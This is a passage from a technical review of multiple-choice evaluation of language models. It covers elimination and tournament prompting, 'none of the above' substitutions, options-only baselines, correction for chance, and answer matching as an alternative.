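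| Dataset | GPT-3.5, direct | GPT-3.5, reasoning | Falcon 180B, direct | Falcon 180B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 81.3 / 97.3 | 86.0 / 97.6 | 91.4 / 97.6 | 78.2 / 92.9 |
| Social IQa | 80.7 / 97.0 | 76.2 / 95.2 | 86.6 / 95.0 | 69.4 / 91.4 |
| ARC | 86.6 / 97.5 | 85.5 / 97.0 | 89.3 / 98.5 | 79.1 / 90.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 72.3 / 98.2 | 81.4 / 96.8 | 89.7 / 96.2 | 77.2 / 95.1 |

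When the two prompts produce different answers to a two-option question, exactly one answer is right. The difference in accuracy between the prompts therefore can't exceed the share of questions on which their answers differ, which was 13% to 28% for GPT-3.5 without reasoning.

Reasoning helped models less when they had to choose the wrong option than when they had to choose the right one. It matched or improved accuracy in 19 of 28 combinations of model and dataset for the right option, but improved it in only 12 for the wrong option, none of them with Falcon. In a sample of failed replies, most errors were either faulty reasoning or an argument that the chosen option was correct. Balepur and colleagues suspect that training text contains many explanations of right answers and few of wrong ones.

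When LLaMA-2 had to eliminate options one by one from full questions, its accuracy fell with each round. The risk of eliminating the right answer accumulates over the rounds. If each elimination has a 95% chance of keeping the right answer, that answer survives all nine rounds of a ten-option question with probability $0.95^9$, or about 63%.

#### Do later models still fail?

Asking a model to eliminate options can lower its accuracy. Zhu and colleagues ended their prompt with "Incorrect Option:" and removed the options whose letters then had high probabilities. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma-3-12B's accuracy fell from 43.0% to 26.5% with one round of elimination, and to 12.3% when it removed options one at a time. Qwen2.5-14B's fell from 50.0% to 33.6% and 28.8% respectively. The drop is partly due to the prompt. A ten-option question has nine correct replies to "Incorrect Option:", so a model may put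 most of its probability on one absurd option and rank the rest almost arbitrarily.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *StateSwap* that two small instruction-tuned models did much better when they had to name all the incorrect options than when they had to name the correct one. The four-option questions came from 17 MMLU subjects and from Chinese medical exams.

| Model | Test | Asked for correct | Asked for incorrect | Overlap |
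|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | MMLU subjects | 65.5 | 65.4 | 75.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Medical | 77.1 | 74.4 | 78.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | MMLU subjects | 66.5 | 68.7 | 73.0 |
| GLM-4-9B | Medical | 75.9 | 73.5 | 78.7 |

The two prompts are now about equally accurate, but on 18% to 21% of questions, only one of them led to the right answer. This range follows from the accuracies and the "overlap", which is the number of questions right under both prompts divided by the number right under at least one. Any change of wording would probably cause some of this difference, and without a comparison between two ordinary prompts, nobody can say how much is due to asking the model for the wrong options.

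Gao and colleagues also ended both prompts with a new token that had no learned meaning, and copied its middle-layer vectors from one prompt to the other. Accuracy rose by 0.9 to 4.4 points. The two prompts therefore seem to produce different internal states in the model, each with something useful that the other lacks. However, this method requires running both prompts and having access to the model's internals.

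Negation also causes trouble outside multiple choice. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) negated questions that models had answered correctly. The models changed their answers in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases, depending on the model, and did so less often when they had been confident.

### Reasons for every option, pairs and tournaments

A prompt can also require the model to consider each option. In *More Bias, Less Bias* (2025), the model first writes an argument for every option as if it were correct. A final prompt then gives the model the question, the options and all the arguments, and the model chooses an option. In one set of results on five tests, the reported changes ranged from −0.9% to +9.1%. A question with $n$ options takes $n+1$ replies, so a fair comparison would be with a vote among $n+1$ ordinary chains of thought. A persuasive argument for a wrong option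 could also mislead the model.

*SATA-BENCH* (2025) tests models on questions that can have several right options. Giving the models worked examples that reason through the options one by one didn't improve their performance, even though such questions seem to require a separate decision about each option.

Comparing options in pairs makes each decision simpler but requires more decisions. Comparing every pair among $n$ options takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, or 45 for ten options, and twice as many if the tester shows each pair in both orders to offset position bias. A knockout tournament, where the winner of each pair goes through to the next round, takes only $n-1$ comparisons, but its result can depend on which options meet first, as *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) notes.

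In a knockout tournament, the right option has to win every match. With eight options there are three rounds, so if it wins each match 80% of the time, it wins the tournament only 51% of the time. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (2024) repeats each comparison and takes a majority vote. With three independent votes per match, the right option would win each match 90% of the time and the tournament 72% of the time, but the tournament would take 21 comparisons. If the model consistently picks a particular wrong option, repeating the comparison won't help because the mistakes are not independent.

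These tournaments mostly compare whole answers rather than the options of an exam question. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) uses a tournament to grade written answers. The 2024 method compares the model's own complete solutions, including their reasoning, and on a multiple-choice question several of these may choose the same letter. Comparing solutions tests whether a model can recognise good reasoning, so it gives only indirect evidence about comparing bare options in pairs.

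### Explicit comparison against ordinary chain of thought

Fu and colleagues designed their elimination method, Exclusion of Thought, to work on top of chain of thought. If the model's confidence levels for its top two options are too close, the procedure drops the least likely option and the model considers the rest again. Adding it to ordinary chain-of-thought prompts raised accuracy by 0.9 to 4.1 points across three models and five datasets. One of the models, an early open reasoning model called Marco-o1, gained 1.8 points on average.

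The baseline in the Exclusion of Thought paper looks too weak to support much of a conclusion. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored only 37.1% on GSM8K-MC with chain of thought, barely above its 35.6% without. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues gave chain-of-thought prompts to four models, including another 8-billion-parameter Llama, and all four scored at least 87% on that dataset. They also reran Exclusion of Thought on three of those models across seven datasets, and it scored below plain chain of thought in 14 of the 21 combinations.

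The Inclusion-of-Thoughts method keeps two options instead of removing the worst. The model first answers with a chain of thought. The tester then replaces the chosen option with "none of the options" and asks again. If the model now chooses "none of the options", its first answer stands. Otherwise, the tester shows the model only the two options it chose and asks a third time.

The results for Olmo-2-7B, given as percentages, show the arithmetic of elimination in practice. The third and fourth columns of figures are calculated from the paper's results and cover only questions where the right option was among the model's choices.

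| Dataset | First answer right | Right option survives | First answer, surviving questions | Final answer, surviving questions | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 80.8 | 92.4 | 87.4 | 91.1 | 84.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 74.5 | 89.2 | 83.6 | 85.9 | 76.6 |
| Social IQa | 70.4 | 88.0 | 80.0 | 80.5 | 70.9 |
| ARC | 84.2 | 93.9 | 89.7 | 93.3 | 87.5 |
| MMLU | 65.6 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 82.4 | 66.8 |
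| GSM8K-MC | 89.1 | 94.5 | 94.2 | 97.0 | 91.7 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 63.0 | 73.2 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 63.8 |

Keeping the model's second choice as well as its first often retains a right option that would otherwise be lost. This raises the share of questions where the right option is still available by as much as 18 points on Social IQa, but the final comparison turns little of that gain into correct answers. Averaged over the seven datasets, accuracy rose by 2.0 points for Olmo-2-7B, 1.9 for Olmo-2-13B, 2.9 for the Llama model and 1.8 for GPT-4o mini. Keeping three options instead of two lowered accuracy on most datasets.

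Unlike most of this work, the Inclusion-of-Thoughts study controls for computation. It compares the method with a vote among three separate chains of thought, using Olmo-2-7B on six of the datasets. Inclusion-of-Thoughts produced about 2.2 times as many tokens as one chain, and the vote used somewhat more than that. Inclusion-of-Thoughts scored 2.2 to 3.4 points higher than the vote on the four tests of science, common sense and social reasoning, but about 1.6 points lower on the two maths tests. Explicit comparison may help when the options are plausible and the model wavers between them. In maths, where a model can work out the answer without looking at the options, another attempt at the problem seems more useful.

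The study is decent evidence that explicit comparison helps small models that write a short chain of thought, but it doesn't show that it helps the strong reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. GPT-4o mini, the most accurate model in the study, gained about as much as the Olmo models, but the researchers didn't run a vote for it because of the cost. Stronger models also have less room to improve, while each elimination still risks discarding the right answer.

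Reasoning models also use the options without special instructions. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that multiple-choice scores predicted performance without options well only when the models had to finish reasoning before they saw the options. According to *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), showing options often makes reasoning models less accurate on questions about what other people believe or intend, possibly because the models look for a matching option instead of following the story. A prompt that makes them consider each option at length could lower their accuracy further.

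## How listed options help a model that does not know the answer

A model that couldn't answer a question without the options can still choose the right letter and get full marks. It may guess correctly. It may pick up a clue, such as one option being longer or more carefully worded than the rest. Or it may recognise the right answer in the list, as someone who can't recall the capital of Australia may recognise Canberra when they see it.

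Recognizing the right answer in a list is a kind of knowledge, and sometimes it is all a user needs, but people mostly ask chatbots open questions. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* cites an analysis of shared ChatGPT conversations in which only 7.2% of requests resembled multiple-choice questions.

### Correcting for chance

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $K$ of a test's questions, each with $n$ options, and guesses blindly on the rest. Its accuracy is

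$$a = K + \frac{1-K}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad K = \frac{a - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}.$$

With four options, correcting for random guessing lowers an accuracy of 62.5% to 50%. Out of 100 questions, the model answers 50 without guessing and gets, on average, 12.5 of the other 50 right by chance. The same correction lowers GPT-3's 2020 MMLU score from 43.9% to about 25%.

The correction can't change the ranking of models on one test if every question has the same number of options. It matters more for comparisons between tests, since a score of 50% becomes 33% with four options but 44% with ten.

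The formula for correcting for chance assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random among all the options. A model that could always rule out two of four options, and then guessed, would score 50% on average, or 33% after correction, without knowing any of the answers. The correction removes the expected gain from random guessing, but not the gain from clues or recognition.

### Hiding the question

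A tester can leave out the question to find out how much the options alone reveal about the answer. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models only the lettered options, followed by "Answer:". The solved examples in the prompt had no questions either. The baseline was the accuracy of always choosing the letter that is most often correct in the dataset.

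Llama 2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2 beat the baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The datasets were ARC-Challenge, MMLU and HellaSwag. Llama 2 did best, scoring 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above the baseline. Larger models generally benefited more from the options.

HellaSwag is an extreme case because people wrote its right endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the two may differ in style. T5, an older model, scored 72.1% on HellaSwag after training on the options alone. After the same training on ARC, it scored close to the baseline, so the larger models must have used something else on ARC.

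Balepur and colleagues tested three explanations, one of which was that the models had memorised the test. They gave the models each question with useless options, such as the right answer under all four letters, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. Accuracy rarely rose above the baseline, so the models probably had not memorised the letters, though this experiment would not have detected a model that remembered only the answer's text.

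Another possible explanation was that some options look right by themselves. Without the question, the models did worse on ARC and MMLU when they judged each option separately than when they saw all four together. They were apparently using relations between the options, as a person might pick the only even number in a list.

A model may also be able to work out the missing question from the options. Given "glass bottle", "metal can", "plastic bottle" and "apple core", Mixtral guessed that the question was which item is most likely to be biodegradable. The real question was which would decay fastest. The researchers examined 50 ARC questions on which Llama 2 had invented a question and then chosen the right option. In 43 cases, one of the options answered the invented question, and 42% of those invented questions meant the same as the original.

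Newer models can sometimes reconstruct a medical exam question from its options alone. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) had 12 models try this, and another model judged whether each attempt tested the same knowledge as the original. The best model succeeded on 26.8% of questions and the weakest on 9.3%. Nobody can tell how much of this was inference and how much was memory. Either way, it doesn't account for most of the models' scores, because when given the question as well, they still averaged 81.0% on questions they couldn't reconstruct, compared with 88.4% on those they could.

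#### Training a model to find the clues

Training can help a model find more clues in the options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to pick the right option without seeing the question, then tested it on new items from the same dataset. The last column shows the results after the correction for chance.

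| Dataset | Options | Accuracy without the question | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 2 | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 87% | 83% |

A random guess is less likely to be right on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, than on MMLU, which has four. But GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options, and a trained model can evidently tell many of them from the right answer.

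These figures measure how many clues a dataset contains, not how many an ordinary model uses. Before training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro without the question. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* also gave models the options alone, but without special training, so they had no chance to learn the habits of one dataset's question writers. After correction for chance, nearly all the models without built-in reasoning gained less from MMLU-Pro's options than from MMLU's.

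### Whether clues explain ordinary scores

A model that can pick the right option without seeing the question may still use the question when it has it. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) tests this with pairs of questions that have the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", but different right answers. A model that ignored the question and always preferred the same option would get exactly one question in each pair right. The style of the options can't reveal the answer either, because both are right answers to real questions.

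They searched six datasets for pairs of questions in which the right answer to each closely matched a wrong option for the other. This produced 820 questions, mostly from CommonsenseQA and QASC, a science dataset. They then ranked 12 base models on the new set and on the original datasets, showing the models the question in both cases.

The rankings were almost the same. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.88 with five solved examples and 0.91 with ten. If there were no ties, four of the 66 possible pairs of the twelve models changed order with five examples, and three with ten.

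This is good evidence that none of the 12 models owed its rank mainly to clues, but weaker evidence about their scores, since clues could raise every score by a similar amount without changing the ranking. The test also predates reasoning models, which are better at using options. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, the worst reasoning model did better from the options alone than the best model without built-in reasoning.

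### Replacing an option with "none of the above"

If a model knows the answer, it should notice when the answer isn't listed. Kadavath and colleagues replaced option D of every MMLU question with "none of the above", which was then correct wherever D had been. An ordinary question only requires comparing the options with each other, and they wanted to know whether models could judge each one independently. Accuracy fell sharply. Even their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose "none of the above" too rarely, and including 20 solved examples in the prompt didn't help.

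A bias against the letter D is unlikely to be the main cause, though it could have contributed. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) moved "none of the above" through all four positions in questions about videos, and Qwen3-VL-8B still failed to use it properly. The models in that study usually gave the option a probability near zero, and removing the right answer hardly lowered their confidence in the answer they chose instead.

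Accuracy also dropped sharply in later tests. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), it fell from about 63.2% to 28.5% when "none of the above" replaced the right answer. The title of *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) suggests a possible reason. A model that picks the least incorrect option will do well on ordinary questions but badly when every specific answer is wrong.

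#### Medical questions

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" in 100 questions from MedQA, a dataset of American medical licensing questions. A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of these 68 questions after writing out their reasoning, and their accuracy was 8.8 to 38.2 percentage points lower on the changed version. Accuracy fell least for the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (from 92.6% to 83.8%) and o3-mini (from 95.6% to 79.4%). Llama 3.3 70B fell from 80.9% to 42.6%.

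The clinician's check matters because many medical questions ask for the best next step, and when that option is removed, the second best may be a reasonable reply. Without such a check, a study could count that reply as a failure.

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from 250 MedQA questions and left another 250 unchanged. They told five models to choose the best answer or to abstain if no option was appropriate. A second prompt encouraged abstention more strongly. The figures are the percentage of questions without a correct option on which the model still chose an option.

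| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt encouraging abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64 | 42 |
| Grok 3 | 75 | 29 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81 | 65 |

#### Recognition or reluctance?

Bedi and colleagues interpret their result as a sign that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning. On this view, a model relies on recognising the right answer and picks a plausible wrong one when the right answer is missing. But a model might also work out that the right answer is missing and still avoid "none of the above", because the phrase is an odd reply or because the prompt asked for the best option.

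The second prompt used by Handler and colleagues shows that models choose wrong options partly because they are reluctant to reject all of them. The prompt added no medical knowledge, but on questions with no right option, the average rate of choosing a wrong one fell from about 70% to 48%. On questions with a right option, accuracy fell by only about one percentage point, averaged over MedQA and a second medical test, for all models except Grok 3, which became too cautious.

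DeepSeek-R1 shows the same pattern. It failed on 16% of questions when the list included "None of the other answers", but on 78% when it had to abstain. The clinician's screening probably explains part of the difference, and much of the rest may come from whether the model could pick a listed option or had to abstain. The wording also matters. In *CLEAR* (2026), a test of 17 models on medical questions, the models chose some ways of declining more often than others, and didn't consistently choose "I need assistance" more often than chance, even after reasoning.

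Reluctance isn't universal. On some questions about farm images, two models were 19 to 37 points more accurate when "none of the above" was right than when a listed answer was, according to *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (2025). If the phrase is right on a share $r$ of questions, then

$$\text{accuracy} = r \times \text{accuracy when it is right} + (1-r) \times \text{accuracy when it is wrong}.$$

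A model that chooses the phrase readily therefore rises in the ranking as $r$ grows, even if none of its answers change.

A good test also offers the phrase on questions where it is wrong. *DialToM* (2026), which tests forecasting of how conversations develop, did this and found that models chose the phrase far less often when it was wrong than when it was right, so they weren't just choosing it whenever they couldn't work out the answer. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 chose the phrase on only 58% of the questions where the correct answer was absent, though it wrongly chose it on just 6% of the others.

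Both explanations therefore seem partly right, and the drop can't measure how many answers came from recognition. Asking the question without options measures this more directly.

### The same questions without options

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested 12 models on 2,576 four-option medical questions, with and without the options. Removing the options lowered average accuracy from 82.3% to 50.9%, and each model lost roughly 24 to 40 points. Correcting the 82.3% for random guessing gives 76.4%, so guessing explains only about 6 points of the fall.

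The remaining 25 points probably overstate the benefit of recognition. The researchers kept every question, including some that make little sense without the listed options, such as one asking for "the true statement" about a molar tooth. A free answer also had to match the one in the key, so a different but defensible answer could count as wrong. The judge seems reliable, since an independent expert, a vet, agreed with 49 of the 50 verdicts they checked.

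Removing the options changed the models' ranking. Two models that Google had specialised for medicine dropped the most, by 40.0 and 37.6 points. Listed options had also made small models look closer to large ones than they were. Without the options, the average lead of a company's larger model over its smaller one grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points, and the lead grew for all six companies.

On questions about the news, accuracy fell less when the options were removed, and the models' ranking stayed the same. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared 850 pairs of replies from six models and found 86.9% accuracy with options and 70% to 71% without. The weakest model, GPT-4o mini, lost 22 percentage points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost 11 on a smaller set of questions.

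*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* found the reverse pattern, with the largest gaps among the largest models. Models above about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when given the options before reasoning. However, a program compared free answers with the key so strictly that a number with too many digits could count as wrong, so some of the gap may come from the marking.

Listed options can lead a model to the right answer even when its calculation is wrong. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), models often computed a wrong value and then picked the nearest option, sometimes after writing that their result wasn't listed. Options also help in other ways, since in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* this happened in only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with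 options and wrong without them.

Rankings without options can also mislead. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), five models scored within about 4 points of each other on a set of image questions without options, so their order means little. Qwen2.5-VL ranked last of the five in that test, with 30%, but first when the questions had options, with about 87%.

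### Answer matching

Free answers are hard to mark because a right answer can take many forms. Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching. The tested model gets the question without options and writes an answer. A second model gets the question, that answer and the reference answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same. The second model doesn't need subject knowledge, so its task is easier than judging the answer without a reference.

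They compared several methods on hard maths problems, where a program can check free-form answers exactly. The table shows how well each method's verdicts on Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the program's, measured by Scott's pi, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |
| Listed options | 0.26 |
| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
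| DeepSeek-V3 judging without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |

The comparison favours answer matching, which marks the same free answers that the program checked, whereas the first three methods give the model a different task. The low figures show that success with options is a poor guide to whether the model can solve the same problem without them. In 85% of the disagreements, the model got the problem right only with options.

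Two datasets, GPQA-Diamond (the hardest questions in GPQA) and MMLU-Pro, needed human markers, and recent models matched answers on them about as consistently as people did. Removing the options lowered scores on GPQA-Diamond by more than 20 points. The best model got about 60%, so a test that had seemed nearly solved in 2025 became difficult again. Without options, Gemma-3 27B also fell considerably in the MMLU-Pro rankings, while smaller commercial models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose.

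### Why testers still list the options

Many multiple-choice questions depend on their options. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that had a single right answer and were specific enough to answer without the list. This removed more than half of the questions, and the rest leaned towards science and engineering. Anyone who wants to test law or history without options may have to write new questions.

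Marking a letter also needs no second model, although a program can still misread a written reply. A matching model might accept an answer that is vague or names several possibilities. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether models could exploit this, but they suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, because a model that does well only under answer matching would look suspicious.

The argument that multiple choice costs less to run is weaker than it was. Across 17 models, answer matching cost about the same as multiple choice or less, because the models wrote longer replies when they had options. Many first solved the problem, then started again when their result wasn't listed. But the models in this comparison wrote out their reasoning, and reading letter probabilities is still hard to improve on for a base model or for frequent tests during training.

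A fixed list of options also helps in studying calibration, because the letter probabilities cover a known set of answers. With free-form answers, the tester first has to group different wordings of the same answer.

Balepur and colleagues recommend that testers who keep the options publish the model's score on the options alone alongside its ordinary score. The options-only score is a stricter baseline than chance, and measuring it takes only one more run with the questions deleted.
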